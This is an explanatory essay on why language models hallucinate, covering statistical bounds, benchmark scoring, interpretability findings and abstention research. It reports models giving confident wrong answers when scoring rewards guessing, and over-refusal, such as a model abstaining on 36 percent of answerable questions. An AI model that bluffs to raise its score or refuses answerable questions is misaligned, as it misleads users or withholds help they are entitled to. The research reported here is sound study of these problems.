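The inequality turns a question about hallucination into a question about classification, which researchers understand much better. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates this with photographs of pets. Given millions of photos labelled "cat" or "dog", a program can learn to tell the two apart. If the labels were the pets' birthdays, it would fail on new photos however advanced it was, because nothing about a pet's appearance indicates the date. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that a model can learn, so large models rarely get them wrong. A person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has never processed the date cannot work it out.

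How often this happens depends on how many facts are missing from the training text, which nobody can count directly. Kalai and colleagues estimate it with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the sightings in a birdwatcher's notebook are of species that appear there only once, the chance that the next bird will be a species not yet in the notebook is also about a fifth. Similarly, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, which Kalai and colleagues call the singleton rate, estimates how often a new question will concern a fact missing from the training text.

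Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only statement about that person. The singleton rate is 20 percent. With N for the number of statements, the theorem says that, with a probability of at least 99 percent,

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The second term is about 0.5 percent, and the third is about 1.5 percent. If δ is zero, the base model will therefore get at least 18 percent of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some training method would keep a calibrated model's error rate below about 20.1 percent, so the lower limit is close to the best that such a model can do. The theorem gives a much weaker limit for smaller collections. With one million statements and the same singleton rate, the third term grows to 11.8 percent and the lower limit falls to 7.7 percent.

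A model may well memorize a birthday that appears only once in the training text, such as in an obituary. The errors in the theorem come from people whose birthdays are not in the text at all, and the single mentions only serve to estimate how often users will ask about these people. The estimate assumes that users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them. If users asked mostly about obscure people, the error rate would be higher.

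The theorem sets a minimum for one kind of error. Nearly every country's capital appears many times in the training text, so the singleton rate is about zero and the minimum is not useful. Models rarely get capitals wrong. References to books and articles also tend to appear many times, on authors' web pages, in lists of publications and in other articles. Yet models have often invented references, so something other than missing facts must be causing those errors.

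Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a model that is poorly suited to the task. Their clearest example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two words before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence beginning with "He", it can use only "out of" to predict what comes next. It must therefore give "her mind" the same probability in both sentences, and if the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. More training text would not help, because the model still could not use "She" or "He" to make the prediction.

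Modern models can use that word, but WikiProfile showed that they often fail to recall facts they have encoded. The first inequality covers these failures, because a model that cannot recall an answer gives it too little probability, but the inequality doesn't explain them. The singleton rate doesn't account for them, so it explains errors about obituaries and village records better than errors about facts in Wikipedia.

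### Is hallucination inevitable?

These results apply to base models, but almost nobody uses a base model as an assistant. The further training that turns it into an assistant can also teach it to abstain when it does not know the answer. This can raise δ, which reduces the lower limit. Vempala sees no reason in principle why further training could not reduce hallucinations to zero, and OpenAI also rejects the claim that they are inevitable. The singleton rate also does not limit a model that looks things up, because a birthday missing from the training text may be on a web page that the model can open.

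Adding "I don't know" to the training text is not enough. The lower limit holds even though Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as a valid response and allow any amount of it in the training text. A base model would learn from such examples how often people didn't know the answer, which is a poor guide to what the model itself doesn't know.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, question whether calibration explains hallucination. Kalai and Vempala (2024) had shown that a calibrated model must hallucinate if enough facts are missing from its training text, which left open whether a badly calibrated model could avoid hallucinating. Working in the same framework, Das and Srivastava find that it usually could not. They attribute hallucination instead to innovation, the probability that a model produces statements that were not in its training text. A calibrated model has to innovate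 when many facts are missing, and an uncalibrated one may too. Either model, if it innovates, will very probably produce some false statements. A model that only repeats its training text never hallucinates, as long as that text is true.

Das and Srivastava also strengthen the older result about the effect of more data. Under its basic assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's 2024 minimum became useless once the training text was large enough, which left some hope that collecting more text would eventually solve the problem. The new minimum depends on how much a model innovates instead of on the amount of text. More data does not make innovation safe, though it can still help by leaving fewer facts for the model to make up.

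The apparent conclusion that a model must either repeat its sources or make things up depends on the strong assumption that all statements missing from the training text are equally likely to be true. The framework counts a statement as a fact if it can occur in the source of the training text, regardless of what it means, so a model in this framework cannot infer one fact from another. Language models regularly make such inferences, as Cyc did about the thumbs of Lincoln's great-grandmother, and they do not treat "two thumbs" and "nine thumbs" as equally likely. The assumption is much more reasonable for birthdays, because there is little to infer them from.

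The 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues avoids part of this difficulty by assuming that statements are already divided into valid and false. Its result about single mentions still applies only to arbitrary facts, each with one correct answer that is independent of the others. Kalai and colleagues report that an empirical study by Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns largely confirmed the relationship between hallucination, singleton rate and calibration.

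### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist, even if further training could in principle remove them, because of how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know." If a model has a probability p of being right, it scores p points on average by answering and zero by abstaining. Answering is therefore better whenever p is above zero, even for a birthday picked at random, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

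Nine of the ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, has another model grade responses from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest a 5 or 6 for a fair response with factual errors, and a 3 or 4 for a response that doesn't help the user, which would probably include "I don't know".

The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining scores zero, then answering earns on average

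p − (1 − p) × L

The expected score from answering is above zero only if p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. To make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold t, a test should therefore set L = t/(1 − t). For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80 percent sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering. At 70 percent, it can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and does better to abstain. At exactly 75 percent, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 0.9 requires 9.

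OpenAI illustrated the problem in 2025 with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini would score −51. Both would have scored higher by abstaining on every question, which would give a score of zero.

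Kalai and colleagues later ran SimpleQA on GPT-5-mini and o4-mini again. This time, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2 percent of the questions and got 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong. They then added a sentence to each question saying that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure. That one sentence cut GPT-5-mini's abstentions to 1.5 percent. It now got 21.8 percent of the questions right, more than o4-mini did, and 76.7 percent wrong. Its right answers rose by about 6 points and its wrong answers by about 56, so it had mostly been right to abstain.

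Kalai and colleagues therefore propose an "open rubric", in which each question states how the test will score the answer. They tried this with four models and a simple method for reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers a question twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree. The table shows scores per question on SimpleQA, first for accuracy when the question doesn't mention scoring, and then with a stated penalty of 1 point.

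| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the check | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 1 with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who wants to do well on an ordinary leaderboard has a reason to leave it out. When the penalty applies, the check raises every score. A hidden penalty would also have favoured the check, but stating the penalty let the models adapt as well. Without the check, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the 1-point penalty was hidden and 0.18 when it was stated.

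Telling the models the penalty did not make them cautious enough. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points and no check, all four scored below zero. Either they answered too many questions on which their confidence was below the threshold, or they were overconfident. A scoring rule alone cannot fix overconfidence. A model that is 99 percent confident that last year's prime minister is still in office will answer even at a threshold of 90 percent. The same applies to the models that advised walking to the car wash, if they did not detect that anything was in doubt.

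The experiment shows which method a leaderboard would favour, but not that leaderboards made the models guess. Showing that would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. OpenAI notes that tests do not directly cause hallucinations. The proposed link is that developers use test scores to choose data, training methods and finished models. This is plausible, but the pressure to score well cannot be overwhelming, since OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though abstaining on half the questions lowered its score. Some developers have also begun to score models differently. According to Horokh and Rizzo, Anthropic used a net score in 2026 that subtracts one point for each wrong answer.

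A single penalty doesn't suit every question, either. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up passenger limit for a lift. An open rubric removes the need to set a penalty for each question, but ordinary users rarely state how sure they want a model to be. The scheme also leaves out answers between a plain statement and a refusal, such as "I would guess", which may be the most useful response to many questions.

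### Familiar names

The scoring argument explains why a developer might end up with a model that guesses, but not what happens inside the model when it guesses. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to something people can recognize, such as Texas or rhyming words. To trace how these affect one another, they built a simplified copy of the model with 30 million features. They then tested their conclusions on the original model by strengthening or suppressing particular features and recording how its answers changed.

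One of the paper's examples is the name Michael Batkin, which Haiku doesn't recognize. Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Haiku continued with "Pickleball". A base model would behave this way, since text with that opening nearly always goes on to name a sport. When a user asked in a chat which sport he plays, Haiku apologized and replied that it could find no definite record of him.

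The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. They were surprised to find that features that respond to almost any chat message switch this group on. The model therefore declines by default and answers only if something suppresses the group. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress it, and Haiku answers "Basketball". When the question is about Batkin, those features stay inactive. When the researchers activated them artificially, Haiku named a sport for him apparently at random, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features in the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified".

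This arrangement fails when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not available. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. The guess is reasonable because Karpathy and the paper are both well known in the same field. Haiku declined when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study. Some of the "known" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper by Karpathy too.

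If this pattern is general, models should be most likely to hallucinate about the lesser-known details of well-known people and things. An obscure question about Paris might switch off the model's default of declining to answer, while an equally obscure question about an unknown village would not. The Karpathy example doesn't show how common such errors are. It also doesn't show whether Haiku had never learned the titles of his papers or had learned them but failed to recall them.

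Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found features that indicate whether a model recognizes a person, a film or another named thing. They identified these features in a base model, before any training as an assistant, and showed that the same features affect whether the chat version refuses to answer. The later training therefore seems to have put to new use a distinction the base model already made between familiar and unfamiliar names. They also found that the features interfere with the parts of the model that normally carry facts about a named thing to the position where the model produces its answer.

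This fits the statistical account. Predicting text teaches a model to complete "plays the sport of" with some sport, and later training adds a tendency to decline. The remaining errors arise because the model answers when a name is familiar, even if it lacks the requested fact. Better scoring could give developers a reason to train models to answer based on whether they have that fact.

The evidence for the mechanism comes from a few examples in models that are now old. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they present those cases. They also had to change the features far beyond their normal strength to affect the answers. Under their explanation, activating the "unknown name" features in the question about Michael Jordan should have made Haiku decline, but it was not enough, so they think they have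 found only part of the mechanism.

The features that lead to "I don't know" also respond to things other than missing knowledge. In further experiments with Haiku, published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, these features became more active when the model played a child, even for a question it could normally answer.

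## Can a model tell what it knows from what it does not?

Language models have some ability to judge whether a given answer is right, to predict from the question alone whether they will know the answer, and to act on such judgements by abstaining. A quiz contestant needs all three abilities. She presses the buzzer when she expects to recall a name, checks the name that comes to mind, and keeps quiet if it seems wrong. A model can be good at one of these and poor at another, so whether it can tell what it knows depends on which ability is meant.

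### Judging an answer and predicting one

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well models that predate ChatGPT could judge their own answers and predict whether they would answer correctly. To test judging, they had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was true. They used the probability that the model assigned to "true" as a measure of its confidence. To test predicting, they trained the model to estimate, before answering, the chance that it would get the question right. Such a prediction could help a system decide whether to answer from its weights or look something up.

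Models can tell what they know from what they do not, to a degree. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) reports that models' confidence in their answers correlated moderately with accuracy, and that models could learn to predict which factual questions they would get right. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) adds that models were overconfident on particularly hard tasks.

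### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, researchers group a model's answers by stated confidence and compare that confidence with the share of answers that are correct in each group. The table shows a hypothetical model's results on 100 questions.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
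| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |

Expected calibration error, the usual summary, is the average gap across groups, weighted by the number of answers in each. Here it is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 15 = 10.5 points. The model is overconfident, most of all when its stated confidence is highest.

A low calibration error doesn't show that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The invented model got 73 of 100 questions right. If it had stated 73 percent confidence every time, its calibration error would have been zero, but its confidence would not have helped identify the 27 wrong answers. Researchers therefore often also report the Brier score, the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. Always stating 73 percent gives a Brier score of 0.197. The model in the table does slightly worse, at 0.205,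 because its overconfidence raises the score more than sorting its answers lowers it. With stated confidences of 60, 70 and 80 percent, it would have scored 0.191.

### Judging without acting

Psychologists distinguish monitoring (assessing what one knows) from control (acting on that assessment). Şenol and colleagues measured both in 14 models, using 3,000 questions whose answers the models had little or no chance of knowing. The questions concerned invented things, events after the knowledge cutoff, very obscure facts, or details missing from a document supplied with the question. They recorded how often each model abstained or hedged, and separately asked it how confident it was. Models that abstained or hedged more often were not reliably better calibrated on the answers they did give, although a study of 14 models could easily miss a modest link.

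The same model can also be cautious in one setting and not in another. Okumura gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, statistics about companies' use of AI that were too weak to establish cause and effect, for example because there was no control group. When asked for academic scrutiny, the models withheld a causal judgement in 92 to 100 percent of trials. When asked for practical advice based on the same statistics, they withheld one in only 7 to 18 percent.

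Okumura then asked the models to reconsider their advice "from the perspective of causal relationships", and between 71 and 100 percent of the responses became cautious again. That request is a strong hint, so the models may not have detected the problem while writing the advice, but they were evidently able to recognize it. Similarly, the models that planned to carry water in a slotted spoon had the relevant common sense.

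### Right, wrong and unanswered

AA-Omniscience, a test run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, measures knowledge and abstention together. The version launched in November 2025 (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025) had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous or easy ones. Models had no access to documents or tools, and were told to answer only if confident, because abstaining was better than being wrong.

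One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. Another model does the grading, and it counts "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect and "I'm not certain" as an abstention. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstaining responses, then

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

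net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer and runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate leaves out right answers, so a rate of 50 percent means that when the model fails to give the right answer, it gives a wrong one half the time, not that half of all its answers are false.

Only three of the 36 models tested at launch had a net score above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth. The table compares three models from the launch with the leader in December 2026. Some figures can be calculated from the others using the formulas above.

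| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | 31% | 5 | 48% |
| GPT-5, high setting (2025) | 39% | 49% | −10 | 81% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 22% | −6 | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 79% | 12% | 67 | 57% |

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that GPT-5 had the joint highest accuracy at launch, but gave so many wrong answers that its overall score was below zero. Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, but answered too few questions correctly to score well overall.

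The test changed in October 2026. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that no longer separated the models, which lowered most scores, so progress since 2025 is probably greater than the table shows. Some of the questions are public, and developers could in principle train on them, but across 86 models the average net scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points.

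Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, an accuracy of 79 percent and a net score of 67, which means it gave wrong answers to about 79 − 67 = 12 percent of the questions. It failed to give the right answer on 21 percent, and on about 12/21, or 57 percent, of those it gave a wrong answer despite the instruction to answer only if confident. This hallucination rate is higher than Claude 4.1 Opus's, but Fable gave far fewer wrong answers overall because it knew the answers to far more questions.

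### When caution is worth more than knowledge

Google's models show how much abstention can change in a year. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked Gemini 3 Pro first for accuracy and net score but measured its hallucination rate at 88 percent. In December 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, had a rate of about 4 percent, the lowest of any model listed.

Carbon knows less than Fable and answers at most about 65 percent of questions correctly. The three highest net scores all belong to settings of Fable 5.2, and the lowest of the three is 64, so Carbon's net score is at most 64. If Carbon is right on A percent of questions, it is wrong on 0.04 × (100 − A) percent. Its net score is then A − 0.04 × (100 − A), which is 64 or less only if A is at most about 65.

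Which model is the better choice depends on the cost of an error. With a penalty of L points for each wrong answer, as in the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, Fable earns 79 − 12L points over 100 questions and Carbon earns A − 0.04 × (100 − A) × L. The two are equal when

L = (79 − A) / (12 − 0.04 × (100 − A))

| If Carbon is right on | It is wrong on | Carbon is the better choice if an error costs more than |
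|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1.4% | 1.3 points |
| 50% | 2.0% | 2.9 points |
| 35% | 2.6% | 4.7 points |

Fable is the better choice for someone preparing for a pub quiz. When checking a drug dose, a wrong answer may do many times more harm than a right one does good, so Carbon is the better choice even if it answers only a third of the user's questions. This calculation assumes that an abstention has no downside, and Fable becomes more attractive if the user then has to spend an hour in a library.

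A low hallucination rate is not very informative by itself. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the lowest rate after Google's models, at 8 percent. Artificial Analysis now counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately in its general ranking of models, with weights of 10 and 5 percent. This gives developers some reward when their models abstain, unlike most of the tests that Kalai and colleagues examined. But a model that abstained on every question would receive the full 5 percent for its hallucination rate.

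### Things that do not exist

The questions in AA-Omniscience are about real facts, so a wrong answer may be a guess or may repeat a false claim from the training text. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, avoided this by asking about things that don't exist, so that anything a model states about them must be made up. They recombined parts of real names into 62,411 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They then asked models whether each thing exists, or asked a question that assumes it does, such as what it means or where it took place.

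Across the whole set, six models with 7 to 12 billion weights each failed to abstain on 16.2 percent of the questions about existence and 33.4 percent of those about meaning. The gap was wider in some stronger models. On a subset of about 1,000 invented terms, Gemini 3.6 Flash failed on 6.3 percent of the questions about existence and 41.6 percent of those about meaning. It could often identify a term as invented when asked directly, but it didn't apply that knowledge when a question presumed the term was real.

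Jung and Gonen also tested whether these results predict behaviour on real concepts. They compared invented concepts with rare ones, which occurred at most 15 times in the document collection, and common ones, which occurred at least 500 times. Eight models, four types of question and two sets of concepts gave 64 abstention rates for each kind of concept. Rates for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.777 with those for rare concepts and 0.306 with those for common ones. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation the two rates have in common, about 60 percent for rare concepts and 9 percent for common ones.

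A developer can therefore use invented diseases to estimate how a model will respond to questions about rare real ones, where its answers are much harder to check. But abstaining, which is always right for an invented disease, may withhold a correct answer about a real one. The models that abstained most often on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on common ones, so some of their success probably came from a general reluctance to answer.

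A model sometimes made things up even when it abstained. Jung and Gonen checked 64 responses in which a model had abstained and found false claims about related things in 11 of them.

Models trained to reason did worse than most. A version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion weights failed to abstain on 67 percent of questions about the meaning of invented terms. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on unanswerable questions from many fields, including mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. Jung and Gonen report that it similarly found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining.

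The cause is more likely to be training than the amount of reasoning. The training consists of problems with answers, so a model never gains anything by abstaining. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b failed on 55 percent of the questions about meaning at its low reasoning setting and still failed on 41 percent at medium, though these figures leave out responses that ran too long to finish.

### Training a model to abstain

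In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) tested this by adding unanswerable questions to the training. One asks for the value of x² + y but gives no information about y. They first trained a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, on 4,600 worked examples that included appropriate refusals. They then had it generate several responses to each new question, scored them, and adjusted the weights to make the better responses in each group more probable. About 30 percent of the questions in this stage were unanswerable. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the scores were as follows.

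| Question | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unanswerable | – | 0 | 0.3, or 1 if the model also identifies what is missing |

The next table shows how the trained model did on a separate test, along with two variants that Liang and colleagues trained for comparison.

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Right on answerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions |
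|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.4% | 48.8% | 18.8% |
| Trained with these scores | 68.1% | 57.2% | 20.4% |
| No penalty for abstaining on answerable questions | 82.4% | 46.1% | 36.2% |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 4.4% | 67.5% | 0.5% |

The last row supports the explanation for the reasoning models' failures, since training only on answerable questions produced the most accurate model but nearly eliminated abstention. Liang and colleagues correctly stress that their model, which also trained on unanswerable questions, became more accurate than it was before training. But it was still 10 points less accurate than the version trained only on answerable questions. It also abstained on a fifth of the questions it should have answered, and on more than a third when it was trained without a penalty for doing this.

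The scores reward a model for detecting that a question lacks information, not for admitting that the model itself lacks knowledge. On an answerable question, a wrong answer loses no points and "I don't know" loses one. A model that recognizes a question as answerable but doesn't know the answer should therefore guess, as it should on most of the tests Kalai and colleagues examined.

### A threshold with a guarantee

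A developer can also leave the model unchanged and decide afterwards which of its answers to show. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a statistical method for doing this that, under certain conditions, guarantees a minimum share of right answers.

The developer needs a sample of questions with known answers and a score for how uncertain the model is about each of its answers. One such score is perplexity, which is low when the model gave a high probability to every word it produced. Suppose the sample has 999 questions and the developer wants the model to answer 60 percent of future questions. The threshold is then the 600th lowest uncertainty score in the sample. For a new question, the system shows the model's answer if the answer's score is at or below the threshold, and otherwise shows "I don't know". The chance that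 it shows the model's answer is between 60 and 60.1 percent.

The second guarantee concerns whether the answers it shows are right. Let n be the number of sample questions, c the number that the model got right, and 1 − α the share of questions it should answer. Let 1 − β be the share of the right answers that pass the threshold, with a small reduction to allow for the limited sample. Then

P(right, if the system answers) ≥ (1 − β) / (1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) × c/n

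If the model got 500 of the 999 questions right, and 450 of those answers pass the threshold, then 1 − β is 450/501, or about 0.898. The lower limit is 0.898/0.601 × 500/999, or about 75 percent. Simple counting gives a similar figure, since 450 of the 600 answers that pass are right. Without the threshold, only about half of the answers would be right.

The method works only as well as the uncertainty score. If the score were unrelated to correctness, about 300 of the 500 right answers would pass, and the lower limit would fall to 50 percent, no better than showing every answer. Xu and colleagues therefore adjust the model's confidence based on how strongly the parts of the network that store facts changed its internal state while it processed the question. Across six sets of questions, an average of 75.0 percent of the answers that passed were right, more than with any other method they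 tried.

The guarantee assumes that the new question is exchangeable with those in the sample, meaning that swapping it with any of them would make no statistical difference. This is reasonable if all the questions come at random from the same stream of users. It fails if the sample is about capital cities and the user asks about a village cooperative, or if an election has changed the right answer since the developer collected the sample. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all questions, so the system may be right on 95 percent of questions about geography and 40 percent of those about medicine. The second guarantee also treats the model's accuracy on the sample, which is only an estimate, as its true accuracy.

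### Does abstaining prove self-knowledge?

A model can also do well on a test of abstention by refusing too much. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on a mixture of answerable questions and questions that nobody could answer because they concerned invented things or left out necessary information. Qwen3-8B abstained on every unanswerable question, but also on 36 percent of the answerable ones. Qwen3.5-9B was much more selective, abstaining on 92 percent of the unanswerable questions and 6 percent of the answerable ones, but its stated confidence was poorly calibrated, with an error of 48 points.

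Even when a model abstains mainly on unanswerable questions, its abstentions may have little to do with what it knows. Meng and colleagues trained a simple program to separate the unanswerable questions from the answerable ones using only their words and letter sequences. Given a random pair, one of each kind, the program gave the unanswerable question the higher suspicion score 98 percent of the time. It had no facts about the world, but it had learned that words such as "observatory", "composer" and "festival" were more common in the invented questions. A language model could use the same clues, so Meng and colleagues do not treat a high abstention rate as proof of self-knowledge.

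In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) used a better test. They asked a model only questions that have answers, let it abstain, and then made it guess at the questions it had declined. If the model has some idea of what it knows, those guesses should be wrong more often than the answers it gave freely.

When GPT-5 mini was told simply to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it withheld 88 percent of the answers that would have been wrong, but also 53 percent of those that would have been right. Zong and colleagues subtract the second figure from the first to get a score of about 0.35, where abstaining at random scores 0 and abstaining on every error and no correct answers scores 1. The same instruction made Llama 3 8B abstain on nearly everything.

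The researchers got better results with a prompt that asks the model for its confidence, lists principles of honest communication and tells the model that it gets 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. Under this scoring, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model is more than 70 percent likely to be right. GPT-5 mini scored 0.44 with this prompt. It would have scored 0.48 if the researchers had ignored its decisions to abstain and instead withheld the same number of answers, choosing those with the lowest stated confidence. So for this model, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than its decisions to abstain did.

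These results show that GPT-5 mini has information about where it is likely to be wrong, but not that the information is about itself. The questions came from a set that emphasizes obscure facts, and a model could do fairly well by abstaining whenever a name looks obscure, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to answer about names it didn't recognize. Any other model could apply that rule too. It would be stronger evidence of self-knowledge if a model predicted its own errors better than a different model could from the same questions.

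## Can anyone outside check what a model knows?

Outsiders can confirm that a model knows particular things, but they cannot list everything it knows, and they find it very hard to show that it doesn't know something. Unlike Cyc, a language model has no entries to search. A fact can depend on many weights that also contribute to other facts, so someone who downloads the weights still can't look up "tetracycline" in them.

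An outsider can therefore check what a model knows only indirectly, by examining the developer's training text, putting questions to the model, or measuring its internal activity while it processes a question.

### What developers disclose

A model can't have memorized a fact that appears nowhere in its training text, although it may still infer or guess it. The full text would be the best evidence of what a model lacks, but few developers share it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. Twenty of these concern data, including the five largest sources of licensed text, the mix of languages, and whether any outside party has direct access. Companies scored 40 out of 100 on average, down from 58 in 2024, and training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about.

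The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the indicators changed and the index covered some companies, including DeepSeek and xAI, for the first time. But most of the companies it scored in both years also did worse, and Meta's score fell by 29 points. IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose much more than most do. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all publish weights but averaged only 30, so downloadable weights do not imply open data, either.

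### Tracing an answer to the training text

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the weights and training data of its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an OLMo response with all 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of that data and shows the user any passages that match word for word.

Reading through that much text for every response would take far too long, so the tool uses an index of every position in the training text, sorted like a dictionary by the words that follow each position. To find the longest match for a passage, the tool looks up where the passage would fall in this order. The longest match must be at one of the two neighbouring entries, because entries that begin with the same words are grouped together. Each step of the lookup halves the number of entries left, so about 42 steps are enough (2⁴² is about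 4.4 trillion).

OLMoTrace repeats the lookup from each word of the response and drops any match inside a longer one. It keeps the matches that are long or contain unusual words, about 23 for a typical response, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. This takes 4.5 seconds on average. When OLMo stated that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", a user could open a web page with the same words and judge whether the page was reliable.

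The model may not have learned the fact from the matching page. Many pages describe the Space Needle, and OLMo may have learned about it from all of them, including pages that use other words. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the response or as evidence for it. To show that a document made a difference, researchers would have to retrain the model without it, as Kandpal and colleagues did for a sample of trivia questions. Retraining is much too expensive to do for every answer.

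A match between a response and the training text may not even contain the response's claim. In an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a response about the singer Celine Dion produces the matches "Her career took off when she won the 1988" and "Eurovision Song Contest with the song 'Ne". Neither fragment states that she won Eurovision in 1988, and the two could come from different documents.

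The lack of a match proves little, because the model may have reworded its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks a match in two, so for snippets longer than 15 tokens the tool was much worse at finding the true source than a method that compares the snippets' overall make-up. Matches can also miss the part of a response that matters. When *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced moral judgements by an OLMo model, 86 percent of the copied tokens were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1 percent were in the decision. This may be partly because the decision is shorter than the reasoning.

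### Questions can show presence but not absence

Anyone with access to a model can question it. If the model correctly names the bassist of an obscure Glasgow band, and the name is hard to guess and not in the prompt, the model must have stored something about him. If it gives a wrong name, it may still have stored the right one, which a differently worded question might bring out. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that WikiProfile's two prompts for encoding may both miss a fact that the model has stored.

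Repeating a question does only a little to show that a model lacks a fact. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 1,000 times in a row. If it had a 0.3 percent chance of being right on each try, this would happen about 5 percent of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The tester can be fairly confident that the chance is below 0.3 percent, but only for that wording. To show that the fact is absent, the tester would have to try every possible prompt and see them all fail, which nobody can do.

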